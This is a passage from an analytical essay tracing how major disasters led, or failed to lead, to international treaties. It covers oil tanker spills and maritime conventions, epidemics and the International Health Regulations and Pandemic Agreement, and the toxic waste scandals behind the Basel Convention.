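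Suing the owner of the *Torrey Canyon* was hard because the ship had sunk and the company had no presence in England. Maritime law lets claimants ask a court to seize another ship with the same owner, but the company had every reason to keep the *Torrey Canyon*'s sister ships away from British ports. In July 1967 one of them, the *Lake Palourde*, entered Singapore harbour to collect two coils of wire rope, and within minutes a court officer had fixed a warrant to its mast. French officials later chased the ship by launch but gave up at the three-mile limit. France arrested it in Rotterdam a year later.

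Claimants also had to prove fault. In an earlier case, the master of a stranded tanker pumped out 400 tons of oil to save his ship and crew, and the oil covered the shore at Southport. The House of Lords ruled that the town could recover nothing, because the discharge had been necessary and the town had not proved negligence. The *Torrey Canyon*'s captain had plainly made mistakes, but English law still let the owners limit their liability to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what the two governments wanted. The owners settled for £3 million in November 1969.

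### The conventions of 1969 and 1971

Britain had asked for new law long before the settlement. Reuters (1967) reported in May 1967 that officials from 16 nations were meeting in London at a special session of IMO, then called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization. In July a British minister told Parliament that a new legal committee had met and that 18 expert studies were planned, according to Hansard (1967), the official record of debates. The committee became permanent, and IMO's *Legal Committee* still gives the wreck as the reason for its creation. In November 1968 member states called a diplomatic conference in a resolution entitled *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters* (1968), an explicit link to a disaster that few treaties have in their negotiating record.

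Maritime lawyers did much of the drafting through their association, the Comité Maritime International. According to one account that Rares quotes, the association's vice-president wrote the first version of the liability convention in the kitchen of Lord Devlin, who chaired its committee. As a trial judge, Devlin had ruled against Southport and said that Parliament could change the law if it thought the public needed more protection.

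The conference met in Brussels and adopted two treaties in November 1969. The Intervention Convention allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's flag state first, and its measures must be proportionate to the danger.

The Civil Liability Convention made the shipowner liable without proof of negligence, with a few exceptions such as war. In return, owners could cap what they paid unless they were personally at fault. The convention set the cap in francs tied to gold, so its dollar value moved with exchange rates. U.S. Naval Institute (1976) put the maximum at $14 million, and Kindt (1984), in *Vessel-Source Pollution and the Law of the Sea*, put it at about $18.5 million.

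According to IAEA's *IMCO*, an account of the maritime organisation's first twenty years, some delegates in Brussels thought the cap too low. A second conference in 1971 therefore created an international fund to pay victims when the owner's money ran out. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund, so the cost falls on them as well as on shipowners. The 1969 treaties took effect in 1975 and the fund convention in 1978, eleven years after the wreck.

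Tanker owners had a voluntary scheme ready sooner, in January 1969. A contributor to *Pollution at Sea* recalls hearing lawyers from BP and Shell discuss the idea in Cape Town. They wanted to dissuade countries with vulnerable coasts from passing their own laws. The industry's interest in common rules predated the *Torrey Canyon* wreck, as these talks had already begun, but the wreck does seem to have persuaded governments that the rules should be binding.

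### American pressure and MARPOL

Wrecks caused a small part of the oil pollution from ships. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1978), Lord Ritchie-Calder, who chaired a British advisory committee on oil pollution, cited an estimate that ships had discharged 1.8 million tons of oil in 1975, including 300,000 tons from accidents. Much of the rest came from routine operations. After unloading, a tanker takes on seawater as ballast to keep it stable. If the water goes into the cargo tanks, it picks up oil that the crew later pumps into the sea.

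In November 1973 states adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) to deal with both kinds of pollution. It limited discharges and required large new tankers to carry ballast in separate tanks. The IMCO account describes MARPOL as part of the work that followed the *Torrey Canyon*, but also cites the rapid growth of the oil trade. The US Congress had also set a deadline in 1972, ordering the Coast Guard to impose its own tanker standards by January 1976 if states had not agreed on international ones, as the service's commandant explained in Maritime Reporter (1973).

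By January 1978 only three states had ratified MARPOL, partly because its rules on chemical cargoes were hard to carry out. A run of tanker accidents around the United States in the winter of 1976–77 revived the treaty. The *Argo Merchant* broke up off Nantucket, Massachusetts, in December 1976. The *Hawaiian Patriot* spilled far more oil, 95,000 tonnes, 300 nautical miles from Honolulu.

President Carter responded in March 1977 with his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* (1977). He asked the Senate to approve MARPOL, called for a special international conference and ordered new rules for every tanker over 20,000 tons entering American ports, whatever its flag. All tankers would need separate ballast tanks, and new ones would also need double bottoms. The Coast Guard published the proposed rules in May.

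Britain opposed refitting old tankers with separate ballast tanks because the tanks would take up about 15% of a ship's cargo space. British shipowners preferred crude oil washing, in which jets of the cargo itself clean the tanks during unloading. A peer in the 1978 debate had heard that refitting would cost about eight times as much as crude oil washing. Ritchie-Calder warned that the United States and Kuwait were prepared to act alone, and that the tankers they turned away would then come to Britain.

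The conference met in London in February 1978, only about ten months after the first call for it. It extended the requirement for separate ballast tanks to much smaller new tankers, let existing crude carriers use crude oil washing instead, and did not require double bottoms. The resulting protocol absorbed the 1973 convention and gave states more time to apply its rules on chemicals. The combined agreement, known as MARPOL, took effect in 1983.

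IMO's *History of MARPOL* attributes the protocol to "a spate of tanker accidents in 1976-1977" but does not name the ships, and neither did Carter. Under the counting rules, the protocol therefore does not count as the result of any individual wreck.

### *Amoco Cadiz*: inspections first, treaties later

On 16 March 1978, a month after the London conference closed, the *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering and drifted onto rocks in Brittany. It spilled 223,000 tonnes of oil and polluted more than 100 miles of coast. According to Kindt, only $30 million was available for a clean-up that cost nearly $70 million.

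European governments' best-known response was a non-binding agreement. Several maritime authorities were about to start checking working conditions on foreign ships in their ports under a memorandum signed at The Hague. After the spill, public anger pushed them to add safety and pollution, and fourteen countries signed a broader memorandum in Paris in January 1982. The Paris MoU, the name of both the text and the organisation that runs it, describes itself as an "administrative agreement" between maritime authorities. The memorandum needed no ratification and was operating within six months. Inspectors can detain a ship that breaks the rules because treaties such as MARPOL already give port states that power. European Union members are now also legally required to inspect ships under a directive, whose current form EMSA's *Regional Memoranda of Understanding* dates to 2009.

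The *Amoco Cadiz* spill also led to a less noticed binding rule, IMO's 1981 amendment to the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requiring tankers to have duplicate steering controls. IMO's history of the convention lists the *Amoco Cadiz* as a reason for the amendment, which took effect in 1984.

The Salvage Convention of April 1989 was more ambitious and is widely traced to the *Amoco Cadiz*, but it does not count because states adopted it thirteen months after the ten-year window closed. Under a 1910 treaty, salvors earned a reward only if they saved the ship or its cargo, so a crew that towed a leaking tanker away from the coast and then lost it could be left unpaid. The 1989 convention entitled salvors to at least their expenses for protecting the environment.

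### *Exxon Valdez*, *Erika* and *Prestige*

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 37,000 tonnes of oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989, which places it 36th on ITOPF's list of major spills. That July the leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for stronger measures against oil spills, and in November 1990 IMO's members adopted the Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation (OPRC). It requires ships to carry emergency plans and report spills, and states to maintain a national response system. It took effect in 1995.

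In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the United States required tankers in its waters to have double hulls by 2015, without waiting for a treaty on ship design. In 1992 the IMO amended MARPOL to require double hulls, or an approved alternative, on new tankers of 5,000 tons or more. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, attributes the worldwide switch largely to American and European pressure, applied despite critics' predictions that double hulls would be ineffective and disrupt the market.

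Existing single-hulled tankers could still trade for years. In December 1999 one of them, the *Erika*, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. IMO raised the compensation limits by 50% in 2000 and adopted a faster timetable for retiring single hulls in April 2001. The European Commission proposed a separate European fund to provide more money for victims, but in May 2003 states adopted a protocol creating a Supplementary Fund open to any member of the existing compensation fund. The protocol took effect in 2005.

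The *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain in November 2002, when work on the Supplementary Fund was already well advanced. The sinking led to another change in the timetable for phasing out single-hulled tankers. Spain passed a law closing its ports to single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil (Steamship Mutual, 2003), and in July 2003 the European Union adopted similar rules for all its members. That December, IMO moved the main phase-out deadline from 2015 to 2010 and banned most single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003) reported that the independent tanker owners' association responded by calling IMO "the appropriate body" to make such law.

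### Why place mattered more than tonnage

The *Atlantic Empress* spilled about fourteen times as much oil as the *Erika*. ITOPF notes that several of the largest spills needed little or no response because they happened far from land. The *ABT Summer* and the *Odyssey* both sank about 700 nautical miles offshore, and their oil did not reach beaches where voters would have seen it.

Polluting a coastline was not enough to change the rules, however. Three of the spills on ITOPF's list happened at or near La Coruña in Galicia: the *Urquiola* in 1976 (100,000 tonnes), the *Aegean Sea* in 1992 (74,000) and the *Prestige* in 2002 (63,000). IMO links only the *Prestige*, the smallest of the three, to a change in its tanker rules. In 1976 Spain was outside the European Community, and when the *Aegean Sea* ran aground, IMO had adopted the double-hull rule only nine months earlier. By 2002 Spain belonged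 to a bloc that could close its ports to a large part of the world's tankers, and there was a specific rule to tighten.

Such a threat gives a port state influence far beyond its own waters. Shipowners who want to trade with the United States or Europe have to meet their standards, and one worldwide standard is cheaper to plan for than several conflicting ones. Countries with large fleets, which might otherwise vote against a costly rule, have to choose between helping to write the rule and having one imposed on their ships. This pattern appears before MARPOL in 1973 and again in 1978, 1992 and 2003. In most of these cases, the disaster seems to have had its effect through the domestic politics of a government that controlled access to a valuable market.

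The threats did not always determine what the treaties required. The United States failed to get mandatory double bottoms in both 1973 and 1978. Acting alone can also weaken a treaty. In 1984 states agreed to raise the limits on compensation, but the new protocols were unlikely to take effect without the United States, the largest oil importer. After Congress passed its own liability rules in 1990, the United States was unlikely to join. States had to adopt replacement protocols in 1992 that could enter into force more easily, and the United States has never joined the liability and fund conventions.

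### The *Titanic* and the 1914 convention

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people, long before any permanent maritime organisation existed. Thirteen states met in London in November 1913 under Lord Mersey, who had led Britain's inquiry into the sinking, and finished the first SOLAS convention in ten weeks. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists its main requirements: lifeboat places for everyone on board, continuous radio watches on larger ships, regular drills and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

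Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the 1914 convention on safety at sea. Britain ratified in December 1914, four months into the First World War, and reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the fighting ended. The convention never took effect, but Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* reports that Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries applied many of its rules through national law.

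In 1929, eighteen states wrote a successor to the 1914 Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention. It took effect in 1933 and kept some of the 1914 requirements. New versions followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version is still in force, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) keeps it current through tacit acceptance, under which amendments take effect unless enough states object by a set date.

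### *Deepwater Horizon* and the fall in tanker spills

The largest accidental marine spill came from an oil well, not a ship, so it is not on ITOPF's list. The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers, and its well leaked for 87 days. A court later put the spill at 3.2 million barrels (roughly 430,000 tonnes), while government scientists put it at 4.9 million (roughly 660,000 tonnes). Both estimates are well above the size of the *Atlantic Empress* spill.

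No worldwide treaty followed the *Deepwater Horizon* accident. The tanker conventions do not cover oil from a well. Indonesia, which said that oil from an Australian well had reached its waters in 2009, asked IMO's Legal Committee to consider a liability regime for offshore drilling, but the committee left the matter to bilateral and regional agreements. The European Union adopted a binding directive on offshore safety in 2013 that cites the *Deepwater Horizon* accident. The United States had less need of a treaty than Britain had in 1967, because most of the damage was in American waters and it could pursue BP under its own law.

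ITOPF counts over 90% fewer tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes than in the 1970s, although the trade in oil by sea has grown. Tankers spilled about 164,000 tonnes of oil in the 2010s, 95% less than in the 1970s, and about 4,000 tonnes in 2025. The improvement has levelled off, with ITOPF (2026) reporting an average of seven spills a year so far this decade, against 6.3 in the 2010s. These figures exclude acts of war.

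The treaties probably account for part of the decline in large spills, but the timing makes it hard to say how much. Just over half of the large spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s, so the decline had begun by the time MARPOL took effect in 1983. Oil shipments also fell in the early 1980s, and some governments had already put parts of MARPOL into national law.

### Outcome classes for spills and wrecks

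| ITOPF rank | Event | Tonnes spilled | Worldwide outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Atlantic Empress*, 1979 | 287,000 | No specific result | None |
| 2 | *ABT Summer*, 1991 | 260,000 | No specific result | None |
| 3 | *Castillo de Bellver*, 1983 | 252,000 | No specific result | None |
| 4 | *Amoco Cadiz*, 1978 | 223,000 | Binding amendment | SOLAS steering rules, 1981 |
| 5 | *Haven*, 1991 | 144,000 | No specific result | None |
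| 6 | *Odyssey*, 1988 | 132,000 | No specific result | None |
| 7 | *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | 119,000 | New treaty in force | Intervention and Civil Liability Conventions, 1969; Fund Convention, 1971 |
| 8 | *Sea Star*, 1972 | 115,000 | No specific result | None |
| 9 | *Sanchi*, 2018 | 113,000 | No specific result so far | None |
| 10 | *Irenes Serenade*, 1980 | 100,000 | No specific result | None |
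| 21 | *Prestige*, 2002 | 63,000 | Binding amendment | MARPOL timetable, December 2003 |
| 36 | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 37,000 | New treaty in force | OPRC Convention, 1990 |
| Unranked | *Erika*, 1999 | About 20,000 | New treaty in force | Supplementary Fund Protocol, 2003 |
| Unranked | US tanker accidents, 1976–77 | Several ships | New treaty in force | MARPOL Protocol, 1978 |
| Not a tanker | *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | 430,000–660,000 | No specific result; binding directive in the European Union | None worldwide |
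| Not a tanker | *Titanic*, 1912 | Not applicable | Stalled treaty | SOLAS, 1914 |

Two of the ten largest tanker spills led to worldwide binding law. The *Urquiola* ties with the *Irenes Serenade* at 100,000 tonnes, and including it would make the result two in eleven. The *Sanchi*, an Iranian tanker, burned and sank off Shanghai after a collision, and the period for counting agreements that followed it ends in January 2028. The classification of the *Amoco Cadiz* is the most debatable, because its place in the top two classes depends on a technical amendment about steering gear.

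## Epidemics from cholera to COVID-19

Cholera reached Europe around 1830, and each port responded with its own quarantine, sometimes holding ships, passengers and cargo for weeks. In July 1851 France brought twelve states together in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, to agree on binding rules for what a port could demand of an arriving ship.

Each state sent a diplomat and a doctor, who voted separately and sometimes against each other. The delegates could not agree on whether cholera passed between people. Several doctors, including the British one, blamed filth and bad air, which would have made quarantine useless. That view suited Britain, which owned the largest merchant fleet and lost money for every day its ships spent in quarantine. After six months the conference produced a convention, but few governments ratified it, and it soon lapsed.

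Five more conferences met between 1859 and 1885 without producing a treaty that took effect. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, worsened the dispute because ships from India could reach the Mediterranean much faster, and Britain did not want other governments stopping them on the way. The German doctor Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883–84, but British officials in India kept disputing his findings, and the Rome conference of 1885 broke up without agreement.

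The first lasting convention, adopted at Venice in January 1892, covered only cholera and only ships heading west through the Suez Canal. That August, cholera broke out in Hamburg and killed more than 8,000 people. A conference at Dresden the next spring adopted a second convention, which required governments to tell one another about outbreaks and limited the restrictions they could put on trade. Cholera eventually led to binding law, but it took about sixty years, and the law protected trade from quarantine as much as it protected public health.

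### Influenza and AIDS

The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, far more than cholera had killed in Europe, but no comparable treaty followed. States already had a forum in the sanitary conventions and a permanent health office in Paris. When they revised the conventions in 1926, they added smallpox and typhus but not influenza. The conventions mainly regulated quarantine at ports, which could do little against a disease that spread so quickly. Wartime censors had also kept much of the early news of the pandemic out of the papers.

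The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, merged the old conventions into a single set of regulations in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more, but the 1969 text required states to report only cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever.

Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and it has since killed more than 40 million people. Within ten years governments had endorsed a global strategy and a declaration against discrimination, but both were voluntary. They came closest to a binding result in December 2005, when members of the World Trade Organization agreed to amend their treaty on patents so that countries without drug factories could import cheap copies of medicines. The campaign for affordable AIDS drugs did much to bring about this amendment, but it came fourteen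 years after the ten-year limit.

### SARS and the 2005 Regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. By then the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the Chinese government had no duty under them to report SARS. In February 2003 a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong province stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

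WHO's members had known about the gap for years. In 1995, the year after an outbreak of plague in India, the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, asked for the Regulations to be revised. WHO's staff first tried replacing the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, such as acute fever with bleeding, but dropped the idea after field trials. They then proposed that states report any urgent event of international concern, whatever its cause. This proposal became the core of the revised Regulations, but governments showed little interest in negotiating the revision until 2003.

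In May 2003, two months after WHO's global alert about SARS, the World Health Assembly set up a group of governments to finish revising the International Health Regulations. The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007, according to Bahrain's Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. The adopting resolution refers to an earlier resolution on SARS, so it meets the condition that the catastrophe be named.

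The new Regulations added several duties:

- A state must assess unusual health events and notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that one may be an international emergency. It has to notify if the answer is yes to at least two of four questions, about the event's seriousness, its unexpectedness, the risk of spread abroad and the risk of restrictions on travel or trade.
- It must keep a contact point that WHO can reach at any time, and answer when WHO asks about unofficial reports of an outbreak.
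- It must build the basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks within five years.
- If it restricts travel or trade more than WHO advises, it must give WHO its scientific reasons.

In return, WHO's Director-General gained the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern and to issue non-binding recommendations. The Regulations contain no penalties, and WHO has no right to enter a country to check a report.

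SARS killed far fewer people than any of the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. But it spread to Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, sharply reduced air travel across Asia, and made other governments see China's silence about the outbreak as a danger to them. WHO was also already partway through revising the International Health Regulations, much as the IAEA already had guidelines when the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

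### Why Ebola in 2014 led to no new treaty

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014, months after the virus had crossed borders. Several expert panels later criticised the delay.

The panels mostly found that governments had not followed the rules they already had. Only about a third of the parties reported having the required capacities by 2014, and nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond WHO's advice. The committee that reviewed the Regulations in 2016 therefore recommended carrying them out properly rather than amending them. WHO created an emergencies programme and a fund for quick responses. Countries began inviting outside experts to evaluate their preparedness, and in 2018 the Assembly endorsed a five-year plan, but all the commitments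 by states were voluntary.

The committee had a good argument, since repeating the promise to build laboratories would not have got them built. The argument also suited rich countries. The Regulations required poor states to build expensive health systems but did not require anyone to help pay for them. Closing this obvious gap would have meant a binding duty to provide money, and the three countries worst hit by Ebola had little power to press for one.

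The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 had earlier led to a more unusual kind of soft law. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of bird flu in 2007, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Rich countries then bought up most of the H1N1 vaccine in 2009. In 2011 the Assembly adopted a framework that does not legally bind states. Under it, laboratories share influenza viruses, and manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO promising vaccines or other benefits.

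### COVID-19 and the 2024 amendments

Countries reported more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and WHO estimates that the true toll was about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. Governments responded by negotiating binding amendments to the International Health Regulations and a new binding treaty on pandemics at the same time, both with a deadline of May 2024.

Only the amendments to the International Health Regulations met the deadline. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) attributes the pandemic treaty's delay to disagreements between developed and developing countries over issues including patents, technology transfer and access to pathogens. Similar disputes nearly blocked the amendments, and the World Health Assembly adopted a much reduced set on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session.

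The amendments had an easier route into force. As the South Centre (2025) explains, WHO's constitution makes changes to the Regulations binding on every member that does not reject them in time, whereas a treaty like the Pandemic Agreement needs ratification. This opt-out rule resembles tacit acceptance at the IMO. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament, WHO sent formal notice on 19 September 2024, and the British government had ten months to reject the amendments or enter reservations. States had cut this period from eighteen months in a 2022 amendment prompted by COVID-19.

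The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. According to New Vision, 11 of the 196 parties rejected them and remain under earlier versions of the Regulations, though they can reverse that decision at any time. The United States sent its rejection the day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). Italy also rejected the amendments, and its representative suggested at the United Nations in September 2026 that they took WHO beyond its mandate and impinged on national sovereignty (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*).

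The main addition is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely between countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each party must also name a national authority to carry out the Regulations. In the text reproduced by the Council of the EU, states must now build the capacity to prevent health events as well as to detect and report them. A new committee of the parties can encourage compliance but cannot punish anyone. A new financial mechanism is supposed to help poorer countries find money, but it does not oblige any particular state to provide it.

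WHO first applied the new distinction in May 2026, when a rare type of Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two more confirmed cases in Kampala. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. He told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee that advises on it (WHO, 2026).

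The 2024 amendments were adopted ten weeks before the window for the West African Ebola epidemic closed. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) attributes them to the lessons of COVID-19, and the British answer refers more loosely to "recent global health emergencies". Ebola therefore stays in the soft-law class, but it would move up if a negotiating paper cited it as a reason for an amendment.

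### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks in January. WHO describes the Agreement as legally binding, but it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Parties to the WHO Pandemic Agreement would have to strengthen surveillance, reduce the risk of diseases passing from animals to people, protect health workers and develop their regulators. They would also have to support drug and vaccine production in more parts of the world. Many of these duties use the word "shall" but leave the decision to each government, through phrases such as "as appropriate" or references to national law and available resources. States must promote or encourage technology transfer on terms the technology's owner accepts, so a company that refuses to share a vaccine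 recipe would break no rule. The agreement explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

The most concrete bargain in the WHO Pandemic Agreement is in Article 12. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. Article 12 puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", but leaves the details to an annex that states have yet to finish.

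### The missing annex

A manufacturer can start designing a vaccine from a genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. Several companies did this in January 2020, after Chinese scientists' sequence of the new coronavirus appeared online. Once a sequence is public, the country that supplied it has little to bargain with. Developing countries therefore want users to accept obligations before they get access, while countries with large drug industries worry that such conditions would slow research.

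*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two proposals that negotiators discussed in July 2026. Under the African states' plan, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union's plan would build on existing laboratories and databases, with several forms of access. Both plans include binding contracts and an identifying code that follows each sample and its sequence, so the remaining dispute is largely about who must sign a contract and when.

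In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations from the earliest stages of research, saying this would burden small companies and tempt users to get their data elsewhere. The objection is serious, because a scheme that companies can avoid will not deliver many vaccines. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get back (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

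Memories of COVID-19 have made compromise harder as well as more urgent. When African states rejected a new draft in March 2026, one delegation after another said it would not allow the pandemic's inequity to be repeated, according to Health Policy Watch. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year. In September, almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the next round called for contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That round ended without consensus on the provisions under discussion, including the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegates said there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

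The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 with the annex unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, the Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex. As of December 2026 it therefore has no signatures or ratifications.

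In September 2026, the United States and a few other countries blocked consensus on even a non-binding United Nations declaration about pandemics, partly because it referred to the unfinished annex. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against and two abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026).

### The dispute over where COVID-19 came from

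Soviet engineers explained the Chernobyl explosion at a meeting in Vienna within four months, but governments still disagree about how COVID-19 started nearly seven years after it appeared in Wuhan, China. A joint team from WHO and China reported in March 2021 that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely, but Tedros, WHO's director-general, said the possibility needed more investigation. A later expert group, reporting in June 2025, thought the available evidence favoured spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided early patients' virus sequences and laboratory records it had requested.

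The origin of COVID-19 matters for the law, because an animal origin suggests rules for wildlife markets, while a laboratory origin suggests rules for research, perhaps with inspections. Pressing for an answer also hurt Australian exporters, because China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine in the months after Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020. The Pandemic Agreement mentions both animal diseases and laboratory safety, but neither it nor the amended Regulations lets WHO investigate an outbreak without the host government's consent.

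It is hard to tell how much harm the dispute did. Governments that dislike inspections would probably have resisted them even if everyone had agreed on the origin, and the Agreement has stalled over samples and vaccines. The dispute most likely affected what negotiators thought was worth proposing.

### Outcome classes

The severity list consists of SARS and the nine emergencies WHO had declared by December 2026. Almost every outbreak leads to recommendations and resolutions for handling it, so these count as soft law here only if they also set rules or plans for later outbreaks. Events in italics are not on the list and are included as earlier comparisons.

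| Event | Emergency declared | Worldwide outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Before the procedure existed | Binding amendment | International Health Regulations, 2005 |
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | Soft law only | Influenza framework, 2011 |
| Polio | May 2014 | No specific result | None |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | Soft law only | Five-year preparedness plan, 2018 |
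| Zika | February 2016 | No specific result | None |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 2019 | No specific result so far | None |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | Binding amendment | Amendments to the Regulations, 2022 and 2024; Pandemic Agreement, 2025 (not in force) |
| Mpox | July 2022 | No specific result so far | None |
| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | No specific result so far | None |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | No specific result so far | None |
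| *Cholera, 1892* | Not applicable | New treaty in force | Dresden convention, 1893 |
| *Influenza, 1918* | Not applicable | No specific result | None |
| *Influenza, 1957* | Not applicable | No specific result | None |
| *Influenza, 1968* | Not applicable | No specific result | None |
| *HIV/AIDS, 1981* | Not applicable | Soft law only | Global strategy and declaration, 1980s |

Two of the ten outbreaks on the list led to binding law, both through the Regulations. COVID-19 will move up to the top class if the Pandemic Agreement ever takes effect.

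Including SARS inflates this result, which is one in nine without it. WHO had no power to declare an emergency in 2003, so SARS is on the list by choice, and it is well known partly because new rules followed. A declaration is also an imperfect measure of severity, since it depends on officials' judgement. WHO never declared an emergency over Middle East respiratory syndrome, a related disease that emerged in 2012, although it had killed 876 people by May 2020, more than SARS did.

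## Toxic waste, mercury and chemical accidents

Nobody publishes a severity ranking for chemical disasters like the ones for reactor accidents and tanker spills. A ranking by deaths would put Bhopal far ahead of everything else and leave out Seveso, where the dioxin killed nobody at the time. The seven entries used here are therefore a judgement:

- the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan (1956)
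- the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy (1976)
- the gas leak at Bhopal in India (1984)
- the Sandoz warehouse fire on the Rhine (1986)
- the toxic waste scandals of Koko and the *Khian Sea* (1986–88)
- the cyanide spill at Baia Mare in Romania (2000)
- the dumping of waste from the *Probo Koala* in Côte d'Ivoire (2006)

Several of these events are famous partly because law followed them, so the list probably overstates how often law follows a catastrophe. For example, it omits the 1971–72 poisoning in Iraq, in which seed grain treated with mercury killed at least 459 people. No mercury treaty followed for four decades.

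### The waste trade before Koko

Rich countries tightened their laws on hazardous waste in the 1970s and 1980s, which made disposal at home expensive. Myslicki, in *From Cairo to Basel*, recalls hearing of an offer to dispose of such waste in a developing country for $20 a ton, when disposal in most rich countries cost $200 to $400. Cusack writes in *International Law and the Transboundary Shipment of Hazardous Waste* that industrialised countries shipped more than three million tons of it to the developing world between 1986 and 1988.

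Governments were already working on how to manage hazardous waste. In 1982 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened experts who wrote the voluntary Cairo Guidelines on the subject. UNEP's Governing Council approved the guidelines on 17 June 1987 and, in the same decision, ordered negotiations on a worldwide convention. Negotiators discussed a first draft in Budapest that October, according to *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2011), an entry in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law.

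Much of the later treaty came from this early work. The Cairo Guidelines already covered advance notice of shipments and a duty to take waste back. An unfinished agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supplied lists of wastes and disposal methods. The United States and the European Community adopted rules on waste exports in 1984. *Hazardous Waste Exports* (Handley 1989) traces the European rules to the clean-up at Seveso, where contractors took away 41 barrels of dioxin waste that turned up in northern France in March 1983.

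### What the dumping scandals changed

The *Khian Sea* left the United States in 1986 with 14,000 tons of incinerator ash and spent almost two years looking for somewhere to unload it. *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Chasek, 2023) reports that the crew left 4,000 tons in Haiti in January 1988 and dumped the rest in the Atlantic and Indian oceans that November.

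In May 1988 Nigerian officials found more than 2,000 drums of Italian toxic waste leaking in a farmer's yard in the small port of Koko. Nigeria seized an Italian ship and recalled its ambassador. Italy agreed to take the drums back, but people in several Italian ports refused to accept them. In Manfredonia, residents went on strike for more than a month and besieged the mayor's office, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

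UNEP ordered the negotiations for the Basel Convention eleven months before anyone found the drums of toxic waste at Koko, Nigeria. The Portal nevertheless credits the coverage of Koko with leading to the convention. Olsen and Princen, in *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, more cautiously call Koko a catalyst for talks already under way.

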